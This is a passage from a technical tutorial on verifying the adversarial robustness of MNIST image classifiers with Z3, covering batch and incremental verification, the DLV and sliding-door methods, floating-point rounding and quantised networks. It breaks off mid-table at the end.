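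These bounds depend on the ε used in training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoid computing them in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024). For each training image, their method searches the box for the altered copy that most changes the neurons' behaviour, then penalises the change. They trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and gave α,β-CROWN two minutes for each of 1,000 images. On a network with about 170,000 parameters, the verifier proved 91.8% of the images robust at ε = 0.2, compared with 71.8% with the older stability term. At ε = 0.3, the figures were 47.4% and 3.9%.

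The older method may be better than that last figure suggests, since its own paper reports 80.68% at ε = 0.3 for a network of about the same size, which was also trained with the sparsity measures. Stable neurons also don't guarantee a proof. Liu and colleagues made more than half the neurons stable at ε = 0.3 in a network with 1.9 million parameters, but the verifier still proved none of the images robust.

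Each of these measures produces a different classifier, and a proof about the new one may not hold for the original. Even removing tiny weights can matter. If a neuron had 784 weights of just under 0.001, deleting them could change its sum by almost 0.78 on an all-white image. The proof is useful only if the user deploys the modified network.

### Shrinking the images

Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels reduces a 28 × 28 image to 14 × 14, and averaging 4 × 4 blocks reduces it to 7 × 7.

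| Image | Inputs | Weights into 32 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 25,088 |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 6,272 |
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 1,568 |

Shrinking the images makes the equations much shorter, so each case should be faster to check. But the number of ReLUs stays the same, and 32 neurons can still produce all 2³² activation patterns with only 49 inputs. The network also needs retraining on the smaller images, which have lost detail.

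A proof for the small network also applies to a classifier that takes a full-size image, averages each block of pixels and runs the small network on the averages, because if no original pixel changes by more than ε, no average does either. The proof doesn't apply to a network trained on full-size images.

Counterexamples need more care because a query that lets each averaged pixel move by ε may return a small image that no permitted full-size image produces. For example, a block with two black and two white pixels has an average of 0.5. The black pixels can only become brighter and the white ones only darker, so the average can move by at most ε/2. The user can avoid this problem by computing the lower and upper limits of the original pixels first and then averaging those.

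### Splitting the work

The simplest way to use several processors is to run a different image on each. For a single image, a user can run one query per rival digit, as described earlier, and skip the rivals that the bounds have already ruled out. Every remaining rival needs its own proof. In Ehlers's MNIST test, for example, Planet checked only whether a certain 3 could be misclassified as a 4. It proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that this could not happen when pixels away from the image border changed by up to 0.08, but at 0.12 it timed out after four hours. The proof at 0.08 does not rule out the other eight digits.

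A user can also divide the input box into smaller boxes that together cover it. If every query returns unsat, the network is robust, while a counterexample in any box shows that it is not. This method suits networks with few inputs but achieves little with 784 pixels. At ε = 0.1, halving the range of a pixel with a weight of 0.05 narrows the neuron's range by 0.005, compared with a full width of 7.84 in the earlier illustration.

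Splitting on unstable neurons works better for MNIST, because each split removes a ReLU's case distinction. Fixing three of these neurons as active or inactive, in every combination, gives eight queries that can run on eight processors. Separate Z3 processes don't share learned clauses, so some of them will repeat each other's work. Z3 can also split a query on its own with the tactic `psmt`, the parallel version of `smt`.

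### Searching for the largest safe ε

A binary search for the distance to the nearest counterexample takes nine queries to narrow the range from 0.4 to below 0.001. The last queries are usually the slowest, because they fall close to the true distance, where the margin is almost zero. Faster methods can narrow the range beforehand. Interval bounds give a distance within which no counterexample exists, and a gradient attack may find a counterexample whose distance sets an upper bound for the search.

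Z3 can also find the distance in a single run. If we replace ε with an unknown e, constraints such as x ≥ x0 − e are still linear, and Z3's `Optimize` object can search for the smallest e that allows a counterexample. In the worked example, this e is exactly 1/10. MIPVerify works similarly. I expect this method to be slow in Z3 for a full MNIST network, and an interrupted run may give less usable information than a binary search, which gives a proved range for the distance after every query.

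#### Reusing learned conflicts

If neurons 3, 8 and 17 can't all be active in a counterexample at ε = 0.12, they can't at ε = 0.1 either, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) adds this rule to Marabou, a dedicated verifier that grew out of Reluplex, and uses the SAT solver CaDiCaL to manage the stored conflicts. Each query inherits conflicts only from queries with a larger ε, because the reverse doesn't hold.

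In binary searches on 1,000 MNIST test images, to a precision of 0.001, reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of finished searches from 160 to 185. The gain is modest, since more than 800 searches remained unfinished either way. Reuse helped more in a spacecraft docking problem, with a 1.92-fold speedup, where the verifier kept splitting a four-dimensional input box.

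Z3 can follow the same rule with `push` and `pop`. In this code, `box_for(eps)` returns the pixel limits for a given ε, and the search assumes that a counterexample exists at 0.4:

```python
lo, hi = Fraction(0), Fraction(4, 10)
s = SolverFor("QF_LRA")
s.add(net + box_for(hi) + [fails])
while hi - lo > Fraction(1, 1000):
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2
    s.push()
    s.add(box_for(mid))
    answer = s.check()
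    if answer == sat:
        hi = mid         # stay in the smaller box
    elif answer == unsat:
        lo = mid
        s.pop()          # go back to the larger box
    else:
        break
```

After a sat answer, the search moves to a smaller box, and Z3 can keep its learned clauses. After an unsat answer, it moves to a larger box, and `pop` discards the clauses learned in the smaller one. Any stable neurons fixed in `net` must be stable at ε = 0.4, the largest value in the search. Because Z3 simplifies less in incremental mode, nine fresh solvers may still be faster.

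#### Warm starts

A warm start can reuse the search tree as well as conflicts. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved the whole search tree of the mixed-integer solver SYMPHONY and started the next query from it. Each branch of the tree ends in a linear problem whose solution gives a bound that stays valid when only the limits change. By the same principle, the multipliers found at ε = 0.08 in the worked example proved robustness for every ε below 0.1.

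The experiments used ten MNIST images, three networks and a one-hour time limit. The first three rows below are for a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

| What differs between the two queries | From scratch | With warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ε, with both queries robust | 730 s | 83 s |
| ε, with both queries non-robust | 142 s | 731 s |
| The image | 1,635 s | 295 s |
| The network | 978 s | 350 s |

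The gain between different images is surprising, because a new image invalidates most of the stored bounds and leaves little to reuse except the order of the case splits. Warm starts between non-robust queries made the solver five times slower. Bosman and colleagues chose SYMPHONY because it is open and supports warm starts, rather than for its speed, so a faster verifier might gain less. Z3 keeps its equations and learned clauses within one solver object but can't load a search tree saved from an earlier run.

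### Verifying images in batches

Test images of the same digit often activate many of the same neurons, so a verifier can prove several of them robust at once. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, do this with BaVerLy, which builds on MIPVerify and Gurobi:

1. It groups images of one class whose activation patterns differ in few neurons.
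2. It computes bounds for each image separately, up to some middle layer.
3. It solves one joint problem for the remaining layers, in which the middle layer's values must lie within the bounds of one of the images.
4. If the joint problem has no solution, every image in the batch is robust. Otherwise the solution points to one suspect image, which BaVerLy verifies separately from the first layer before continuing with the rest.

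Because of the last step, BaVerLy still gives an exact answer for the original network on every image. On sets of up to 100 images from one class, it was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying them one by one. The best case was a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, where the total time fell from 24 hours to 6. On the first 100 MNIST test images, which mix all ten digits, it was 1.4 to 2.6 times faster.

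Joining the images at the input would not work. Even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 at some pixel, so a box around any two images also contains many others. In a test on a small convolutional network, ten hours of computation proved at most two images robust.

Z3 accepts the "one of the images" condition directly as an `Or` of boxes, whereas a mixed-integer program needs extra 0-or-1 unknowns to express it. The user would still have to write the grouping and the separate checks. Grouping would not help with the 784-32-10 classifier, because the images can only be joined after its single hidden layer. The joint problem would then treat the hidden neurons as independent, as interval bounds do. In the two-input example, treating them as independent gave a margin of −0.12 even though the network is robust.

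## Two published methods that use Z3 on MNIST classifiers

Two research groups have applied Z3 to MNIST classifiers without encoding a whole ReLU network in one query. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) checks an ordinary network one layer at a time, and only for a limited set of changes. Zhang and colleagues replace ReLU with an activation function that gives the network far fewer activation patterns, and check one pattern per Z3 query. Both methods find counterexamples, but neither group proved local robustness over an input box for an ordinary MNIST network.

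### DLV: one layer at a time

Huang and colleagues' tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), works with activations, the values that a layer's neurons take on a given image. In the starting layer, DLV selects the activations furthest from the layer's average, because changes to extreme values seem most likely to change the class. It then defines a region around the original activations by letting each selected activation vary within a fixed range and holding the others constant. Huang and colleagues assume that a person would give everything in this region the same label, so they count any change of class inside it as an error.

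DLV explores the region in fixed steps called manipulations. Each manipulation raises some of the selected activations by a step, lowers others by a step and leaves the rest alone. Repeated manipulations produce a grid of points. If DLV finds no change of class on the grid, it reports the layer as safe and moves to the next layer, with a new region and new steps. It stops when it finds a change of class or reaches the output layer.

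A small example from the paper shows why DLV checks more than one layer. The network has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, and it classifies points as above or below a curve. The region around the point (3.59, 1.11) extends by 1 in each direction, and steps of size 1 give nine grid points. All nine have the same class even though the class changes elsewhere in the region, so the input layer wrongly passes the check. DLV then varies two neurons in the first hidden layer, by up to 3.6 and 3.52, and finds a grid point with the other class.

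Z3 has three jobs in this process:

- **Regions:** Z3 checks that the next layer's region, mapped back, covers the whole current region. If it doesn't, DLV enlarges it.
- **Steps:** Z3 looks for step sizes that let a chain of steps in the next layer reproduce each step in the current one.
- **Images:** Z3 works backwards from changed activations to an image that produces them. DLV then runs the network on that image to get its class.

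The formulas for regions and steps contain "for all", unlike the quantifier-free queries in the earlier sections. None of the three jobs requires Z3 to compare the ten scores. DLV uses the network to classify each image, so any counterexample it returns is an image that the running program misclassifies.

Matching the steps exactly made them too small to be practical, so DLV allows an approximate match, in which a step only has to end between two neighbouring grid points of the next layer, within a set precision.

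The grid is still too large to search in full. If each of 40 activations can take three values, there are 3⁴⁰ (about 12 billion billion) combinations. Huang and colleagues divide the activations into groups of five, called features, and assume that the groups act independently. Each group has only 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so eight groups need about 2,000 checks. However, changes to two groups may be harmless separately but change the class together. DLV finds such an error only if its search happens to combine them.

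### DLV on MNIST

The MNIST network in the paper has two convolutional layers, an accuracy above 99% and 600,810 parameters, about 24 times as many as the 784-32-10 classifier. Its first layer computes 21,632 activations. DLV could change at most 150 of them, each by adding or subtracting 1. For most images, DLV changed the class by altering at most 100 activations, and for some, at most 30. Each search took up to several minutes on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

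With a limit of 40 activations, DLV checked images through to the output layer and reported them safe. Huang and colleagues don't say how many images passed or how long these checks took.

DLV can run on large networks because it tests few of the possible changes. It also ran on VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, where it varied at most 20,000 of the 3.2 million activations in the second layer.

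Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attacks, FGSM and JSMA, on 500 randomly chosen MNIST images. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues described in the first section. JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map algorithm, uses derivatives to choose a few pixels and changes them by an amount that depends on a setting θ. The distances appear to be averages per pixel.

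| Method | Images misclassified | Mean change | Root mean square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DLV, up to 75 activations | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| DLV, up to 150 activations | 79% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| DLV, up to 450 activations | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
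| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

At success rates of 97% or more, JSMA made the smallest changes and FGSM the largest. Neither distance suits FGSM, which limits the largest change to any one pixel. FGSM was the fastest, while DLV took one to two minutes per image and JSMA took about ten minutes to try all ten classes.

This comparison only measures how well each method finds counterexamples, and JSMA did that better than DLV. With 150 activations, DLV found no counterexample for 21% of the images. That doesn't prove that these images are safe, because DLV followed only a single search path in this test.

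### Between the grid points

Katz and colleagues object that a "safe" result from DLV holds only if the finite grid correctly represents the continuous region. The predicted class might change between two neighboring grid points and change back before the second. Reluplex treats the region as continuous, so it can rule this out.

Huang and colleagues justify the grid by noting that image files store pixels in discrete levels. They also prove that checking the grid is enough if every step is minimal, meaning that no point partway along a step is classified differently from both ends. If the steps are too coarse, DLV can refine them in later layers. They add that Reluplex has to encode the full network and had handled only 300 ReLUs. This is a fair point about scale, but it doesn't make DLV's result a proof.

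If the grid moves in steps of one grey level in the input layer, checking every grid point would cover every storable image in the input box. But the box holds far too many grid points, and Huang and colleagues call such a search impractical. Their main MNIST tests start in the first hidden layer instead.

The argument from discrete pixels doesn't work for hidden layers, because their activations have no natural smallest step, except in quantised networks, which bit-vector solvers can handle exactly. DLV's step of 1 is just a setting. Storable images produce a finite set of activations, but these need not lie on DLV's grid. The first layer computes 21,632 activations from 784 pixels, so the activations can't vary independently and most combinations match no image. If Z3 finds no image for a grid point, DLV discards the point. This is correct for that point, but real images whose activations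 lie between grid points remain unchecked.

Huang and colleagues say they cannot confirm that the steps DLV uses meet the minimality condition, so the condition doesn't close this gap. Refinement makes the steps finer but doesn't show that they are fine enough. The theorem used to infer one layer's safety from the next layer's also assumes an exact match between steps, but the MNIST tests allowed a precision of 1, as large as the step itself.

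The region's meaning in a hidden layer is also unclear. The blog post *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* points out that people would struggle to judge whether a list of activations is close to what it should be.

I would therefore treat the result for 40 activations as a systematic search that found no counterexample. The result doesn't prove local robustness, and it can't be converted into a value of ε.

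### Sliding door networks

Zhang and colleagues let pixels take any real value, as in the standard ReLU encoding, but change the network to use sliding door activations, which *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced.

Each layer divides its n neurons into groups of k. The first group whose sums are all positive is the active door, and the layer multiplies its values by a constant α greater than 1. The first group whose sums are all negative is the inactive door, and its values become 0. All other groups pass through unchanged, including any negative values. With α = 2 and groups of two, a layer might look like this:

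| Group | Sums | Role | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −2 | Mixed signs | 1, −2 |
| 2 | 0.5, 3 | Active door | 1, 6 |
| 3 | −1, −4 | Inactive door | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | All positive, but not the first such group | 2, 1 |

Once the two doors are fixed, the layer is linear. Each door is one of the n/k groups or is missing, so a layer has at most (n/k + 1)² activation patterns, compared with 2ⁿ for ReLUs. For 32 neurons in groups of four, that is at most 81 patterns instead of 4.3 billion. The exact number is 73, because the same group can't be both doors.

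The pattern counts of successive layers still multiply. The smallest MNIST network that Sun and colleagues tested has a layer of 64 neurons in 16 groups, followed by a layer of 24 neurons in 12 groups, which gives 273 × 157 = 42,861 patterns. The same number of ReLUs would have 2⁸⁸ patterns, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

Sliding doors make the network less accurate. This one classified 95.08% of the images correctly, compared with 97.80% for an ordinary network of the same size, so it made more than twice as many errors. With 220 neurons, the figures were 95.45% and 98.28%. As with any replacement network, a proof applies only to the sliding door version.

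### Searching for images on a class boundary

Zhang and colleagues want to analyse global robustness, which doesn't depend on a particular test image. No useful classifier can be robust at every possible image, because some images always lie so close to a boundary between classes that a small change moves them across it (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024, *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*). Zhang and colleagues therefore look for boundary images that still resemble a digit, and treat all images within a small distance of one as dangerous.

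To express "resembles a 7" as a constraint, the method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code of 64 numbers and then reconstructs the image from it. The method averages the codes of all the 7s in the training set and decodes the average into a prototype 7. Z3 may then return only images in which every pixel is within 0.2 of the corresponding pixel in the prototype.

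Each query concerns one digit, one rival and one activation pattern. It requires that:

- every pixel is between 0 and 1 and within the radius of the prototype
- the sums in the active door are positive and those in the inactive door are negative
- each layer follows the linear equations for this pattern
- the digit and its rival have equal scores, and no other score is higher
- the image doesn't fit any pattern that Z3 has already checked

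All of these conditions are linear except the last, which adds an "or" for each earlier pattern and makes later queries longer. The last condition is needed because a door must be the first suitable group. For example, if groups 2 and 4 are both all positive, Z3 first checks the patterns with group 2 as the active door, and the last condition then excludes the image from the queries for group 4.

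The paper creates its solver with this line:

```python
s = Then('simplify', 'normalize-bounds', 'solve-eqs', 'smt').solver()
```

The tactic `normalize-bounds` shifts unknowns so that their lower limits become 0. Zhang and colleagues say the tactics helped but give no solving times with or without them.

The printed listing for the activation step has an indexing error. For group j, it uses neuron j + l instead of neuron j·k + l.

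### What the boundary search found

For each digit, Zhang and colleagues first tried the next digit as the rival, with 0 following 9. If Z3 found no image within an unspecified time limit, they tried another rival. They show boundary images for all ten digits, and adversarial examples that they obtained by requiring the digit's score to be slightly lower than the rival's.

All of these images come from sat answers. The paper reports no digit for which Z3 ruled out every rival and every pattern, so it does not prove global robustness for any digit. Moving on after a timeout is a reasonable way to find examples, but it leaves the pair of digits that timed out undecided. On the network with 42,861 patterns, a full search over all 90 ordered pairs would take up to 3.9 million queries.

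Zhang and colleagues suggest finding all the dangerous regions by generating enough boundary images, but only unsat answers can show that there are no more to find, however many images Z3 generates. Sun and colleagues demonstrated a full global check only on an artificial dataset with two inputs, and that check still used random sampling to find neighbouring regions. Their adversarial examples for MNIST came from a network trained on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

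### What a complete search would prove

If Z3 returned unsat for every pattern and every rival, this would rule out any change of class near the prototype for a ReLU network that classifies the prototype correctly. The network's scores change continuously, so its prediction can't change from 7 to 1 without a tie somewhere in between.

Sliding door networks don't have this property. Suppose α = 2 and the active door has sums of 0.01 and 3, so its outputs are 0.02 and 6. If a tiny change to the image turns 0.01 into −0.01, the group is no longer a door and its second output drops from 6 to 3. If the score for 7 equals this output and the score for 1 is always 4, the class changes from 7 to 1 without a tie. Sun and colleagues mention such jumps in one of their proofs. A query that requires equal scores misses this error, but the standard robustness query would find it because it only requires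 the rival to score at least as high.

The prototypes also represent very few handwritten digits. Any two images within 0.2 of the same prototype differ by less than 0.4 at every pixel, and even the closest two MNIST test images differ by 0.33 at some pixel. Each prototype's box therefore probably contains very few test images, if any. Zhang and colleagues propose using several prototypes per digit and show ten for each, but that would still give only 100 small boxes.

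Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that there is generally no formal description of meaningful images, so they use the network's confidence instead. They look for the smallest δ such that a given kind of change cannot alter the classification when one class leads all others by at least δ. This covers every possible image, including noise, and works for ordinary ReLU networks. Their verifier, VHAGaR, uses mixed-integer programming instead of Z3, and gives lower and upper bounds on δ if it runs out of time. For a convolutional MNIST network, it found the exact δ within three hours in one case, where blackening a 3 × 3 square at the centre of an image changes the classification from 2 to 3.

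## Exact arithmetic and the network that actually runs

Z3 proves facts about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed classifier usually works with 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every step, so its scores differ slightly from those in the proof. These differences can change the predicted class only when the top two scores are nearly equal, and an unsat result doesn't rule that out. It means that the original class has the highest score throughout the input box, but its lead may be as small as 0.0000001.

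### From stored weights to fractions

A weight of 0.05 stored in 32 bits is about 0.0500000007, and Z3 can hold that stored value exactly as a fraction. According to its documentation, z3_sys, a Rust library for calling Z3, accepts real numbers as decimals or fractions, and Z3's own documentation shows the text "1/5" becoming the fraction 1/5. The function `exact` relies on fraction input, so Z3 receives the stored value unchanged.

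Writing `0.05 * x` gives Z3 a number slightly different from the stored weight. The Python interface converts the weight to text, and Z3 reads the text as an exact decimal. Python and NumPy print a short decimal that identifies the stored number rather than its full value, so Z3 receives 1/20. For a 32-bit weight near 0.05, the difference is at most 0.0000000019. If all 784 weights of a neuron were off by that much in the same direction, its sum on an all-white image would be off by 0.0000015.

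NumPy's 32-bit weights should go through `float()` before `exact`, because older versions of Python's `Fraction` reject them. The conversion doesn't change their values, since every 32-bit float is also a 64-bit float.

### Rounding at run time

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The effect of rounding is easier to see on an imaginary machine with three decimal digits, which adds from left to right and rounds after each addition:

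| Score | Exact result | Machine's result |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + 0.004 + 0.004 | 1.008 | 1.00 |
| B = 1 + 0.007 | 1.007 | 1.01 |

In exact arithmetic, A wins by 0.001. The machine rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice, which loses both small terms of A, and it rounds 1.007 up to 1.01, so B wins. If it added the two small terms first, A would also come to 1.01 and the scores would tie.

The same thing happens with 32-bit numbers on a smaller scale:

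```python
import numpy as np
f = np.float32
A = f(1) + f(5e-8) + f(5e-8)
B = f(1) + f(7e-8)
print(A > B, B > A)
```

This prints `False True`, although the exact value of A is larger by about 0.00000003.

A network's weights don't determine the order of addition, and different programs use different orders. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways of computing convolutional layers in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. The five methods gave slightly different first-layer outputs on the MNIST test images, so one set of weights can give several slightly different classifiers.

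### Pixels with 256 values

The pixel values in a Z3 counterexample may need rounding to the nearest grey levels, which are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. This changes each pixel by up to 0.002. For a neuron with 784 weights of average size 0.05, rounding could change the weighted sum by up to 0.077, enough to undo many counterexamples.

An ε of 0.1 corresponds to 25.5 grey levels, but pixels in a stored image change only in whole levels, so by at most 25. A user who cares only about stored images can therefore set ε to 25/255, or about 0.098, without excluding any that 0.1 would allow. The edges of the input box then fall on grey levels, so rounding a counterexample's pixels to the nearest level keeps it in the box.

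If the network classifies the rounded image correctly, Z3 can search the grey levels directly:

```python
p = [Int(f"p_{i}") for i in range(784)]
s = Solver()
s.add(net + box + [fails])
s.add([x[i] == ToReal(p[i]) / 255 for i in range(784)])
```

The query now has 784 whole-number unknowns and will probably take much longer. It is worth running only after the real-valued query returns sat.

### Proofs that fail on the running network

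Jia and Rinard looked for images that MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier from the previous sections, had wrongly certified as robust. They used a small convolutional MNIST network with ε = 0.1. They took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. Then they searched the box around each darkened image for an input whose top two class scores were so close that rounding error would change the predicted class. The search succeeded on between one and seven of the 32 images for each of the five implementations.

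These images are unusual because Jia and Rinard chose them to be as close as possible to failing. MIPVerify's solver also rounds, so some of the errors may come from the verifier and not the network. Z3 would avoid only the verifier's errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original images robust but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds happened to keep it from wrongly certifying any of the darkened images.

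A dishonest designer can cause much larger errors. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, note that in 64-bit arithmetic 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020. They used this cancellation to hide a switch in an MNIST classifier. Brightening one corner pixel changes the predicted digit, but the switch disappears in the verifier's rounded calculations. MIPVerify reported counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original network, although the correct figure was 100%.

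Z3 should catch this trick, because exact arithmetic doesn't round away the small term. To protect verifiers that do round, Zombori and colleagues propose adding tiny random noise to the network's weights. Noise of one part in a billion disabled the switch about half the time and didn't affect accuracy. In a noisy network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify found it on 98.3% of the test images.

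Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not account for rounding errors in the running network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, demonstrates this with a certifier that calculates in exact fractions, as Z3 does. The certifier computes a limit on how fast the margin can change as the image changes, and approves an image if its margin is larger than this limit times ε. Distances are Euclidean.

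For normally trained networks, Murray found false approvals only at tiny distances, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At ε = 0.3, the usual setting for the MNIST network, Murray searched for false approvals among storable images and found none. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but at run time it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 images, and for 24 of them Murray found a storable image within ε that the running network classifies differently.

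Rounding is therefore a minor concern for someone who trained the network themselves but a serious one for someone who received it from a stranger. Murray's certifier usually leaves some room for rounding because it overestimates how fast the margin can fall, but Z3 finds the exact limit and leaves none.

### Requiring a margin

The simplest remedy is to make Z3 prove a lead too large for rounding error to reverse. We can work out how large it must be by bounding the rounding error of the 784-32-10 network.

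Each 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. A product in the first layer goes through at most about 785 roundings before the neuron's sum is complete, so its relative error is at most about 0.000047. With weights of average size 0.05, the sizes of the products add up to at most 39.2, which limits the error of the sum to about 0.0018. The ReLU adds no error, because it either copies a number or returns 0. If the 32 weights into each score have an average size of 0.2, each score can be off by 32 × 0.2 × 0.0018, or about 0.012. Rounding in the last layer adds very little. The errors in two scores can have opposite signs, so their difference can be off by about 0.024.

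A required lead of 0.03 therefore covers all rounding in this example:

```python
slack = Q(3, 100)
fails = Or([y[k] >= y[c] - slack
            for k in range(10) if k != c])
```

If Z3 returns unsat, the original class leads by more than 0.03 throughout the box, so the running network will also choose it. If Z3 returns sat, the image it finds may be a false alarm in which the original class still leads by, say, 0.02, so the user has to run the network on that image to check.

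Actual errors are usually much smaller than this limit because most rounding errors cancel. The largest lead that Jia and Rinard's search overcame was 0.00032. The limit holds for every order of addition, so it covers any program that adds up the same products in 32-bit arithmetic. It doesn't cover Winograd convolution, a faster method that calculates different intermediate values. It also doesn't work for chips that use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, because 785 roundings in that format could produce an error larger than the sum.

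Jia and Rinard warn against guessing the margin, or proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for ε = 0.09999. Neither gives a guarantee, because someone can design a network with arbitrarily large rounding errors. With Murray's biases of one million, a margin of 0.03 would be far too small. The margin has to be calculated from the network's actual weights and biases.

Murray gives such a calculation for ReLU networks of any depth. It bounds the rounding error over the whole region around the image, rules out overflow, and adds the error bound to the margin the certifier requires. The resulting program rejected every approval that Murray had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program itself is written in Python and has not been formally verified.

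### Z3's floating-point theory

Z3 can also reason about floating-point numbers directly, with their rounding included. Here is the sum of the first hidden neuron in 32-bit arithmetic, before the bias:

```python
F = Float32()
xf = [FP(f"xf_{i}", F) for i in range(784)]
acc = FPVal(0.0, F)
for i in range(784):
    prod = fpMul(RNE(), FPVal(W1[0][i], F), xf[i])
    acc = fpAdd(RNE(), acc, prod)
```

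`RNE()` selects rounding to the nearest number, with ties going to the one whose last binary digit is 0. The formula describes one order of addition. Many processors multiply and add in one step and round only once, and the formula must use `fpFMA` to model this. A proof therefore covers one version of the program and may not hold on a different graphics card.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Z3 translates floating-point operations into true-or-false variables for individual bits. Multiplying two 24-digit binary numbers takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, and the network has 25,408 multiplications, so the query starts with 14.6 million one-bit products. Z3 can drop about half of them, because the weights are constants and many of their digits are 0. But it also has to encode the additions, each of which involves shifting one number to line up the digits and then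 rounding the result. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* calls verification methods for this arithmetic extremely inefficient. For now, the floating-point theory is more useful for checking a single neuron or a rounding bound than for verifying a whole MNIST network.

### Networks that calculate with integers

Phones and small devices often run quantised networks, which store weights and values as integers of a few bits. Integer addition involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result as long as no sum overflows. The network still rounds, but only at predetermined steps that a formula can describe exactly.

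In 2020, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, introduced the first complete verification method for such networks with more than one bit. Their networks store a number a as the integer nearest to 2ᶠa, where F is the number of binary digits after the point. With F = 4, everything is in sixteenths. The neuron from the first section, with weights 0.5 and −1, bias 0.1 and inputs 0.8 and 0.2, then works as follows:

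1. The weights become 8 and −16, the bias 2, and the inputs 13 and 3.
2. The weighted sum is 8 × 13 − 16 × 3 = 56.
3. Both factors were in sixteenths, so the neuron divides by 16 and drops the fraction, which gives 3.
4. Adding the bias gives 5, or 5/16 = 0.3125. The exact value is 0.3.
5. The activation function turns negative results into 0 and also caps large ones. Giacobbe and colleagues use a cap of 7, which is 112 in sixteenths.

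Z3 can express these steps with bit-vectors, which are integers with a fixed number of binary digits:

```python
def neuron(ws, xs, bias, F=4):
    acc = BitVecVal(0, 26)
    for w, v in zip(ws, xs):
        acc = acc + w * v
    s = (acc >> F) + bias
    top = 7 * 2**F
    return If(s < 0, 0, If(s > top, top, s))
```

The operator `>>` shifts the bits right by f places, which divides by 2ᶠ and drops the fraction. A product of two 8-bit numbers needs up to 16 bits, and adding 784 such products needs another ten, so 26 bits are enough to prevent overflow.

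A bit-vector solver usually turns the whole formula into logic gates and passes it to a SAT solver. The simplex method doesn't help, because rounding turns the activation function from two straight lines into a staircase with many flat steps.

How the additions are grouped also affects solving time. The code above adds the products one after another, so the first product passes through 784 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues split each sum into halves repeatedly, which reduces this to about ten. Both versions give the same result, but the balanced one was much faster to solve.

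### Which verdicts survive quantisation

Giacobbe and colleagues tested a 784-64-32-10 network on 300 MNIST images. They allowed each pixel to change by one grey level for the first 200 images and by two for the rest, so ε was below 0.01. Each query had a limit of 16 hours. Z3 timed out on the smallest version, a 6-bit network, with both ways of adding. Yices also timed out, and CVC4 ran out of memory. Only Boolector, a solver specialised in bit-vectors, finished. With sequential addition, it took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes at 6 bits and timed out on anything larger.

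The table gives Boolector's times with balanced sums and compares the results with those of Reluplex, which treated the original network as a function of real numbers. The percentages refer to the 244 images for which every method finished.

| Bits | Median time | Real-valued network robust, quantised one not | Quantised network robust, real-valued one not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 25.0% | 3.3% |
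| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The first percentage column shows how often a proof about the original network would have been wrong for the quantised one. Much of the 25% at 6 bits probably comes from poor accuracy, since that network classified only 73.4% of these images correctly even when they were unaltered. The 0.4% at 10 bits is a single image. One in five of the counterexamples found for the real-valued network were not counterexamples for the 10-bit version.

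More bits don't always make an image's classification more robust. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 with two, and to 3/8 with three. Suppose that the score for 7 is 16 times this value and that the score for 1 can reach 4.5 somewhere in the box. The score for 7 is then 8, 4 or 6, so 1 can beat 7 with two digits but not with one or three. Rounding the weights doesn't matter for this example.

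| Digits after the point | Rounded value | Score for 7 | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
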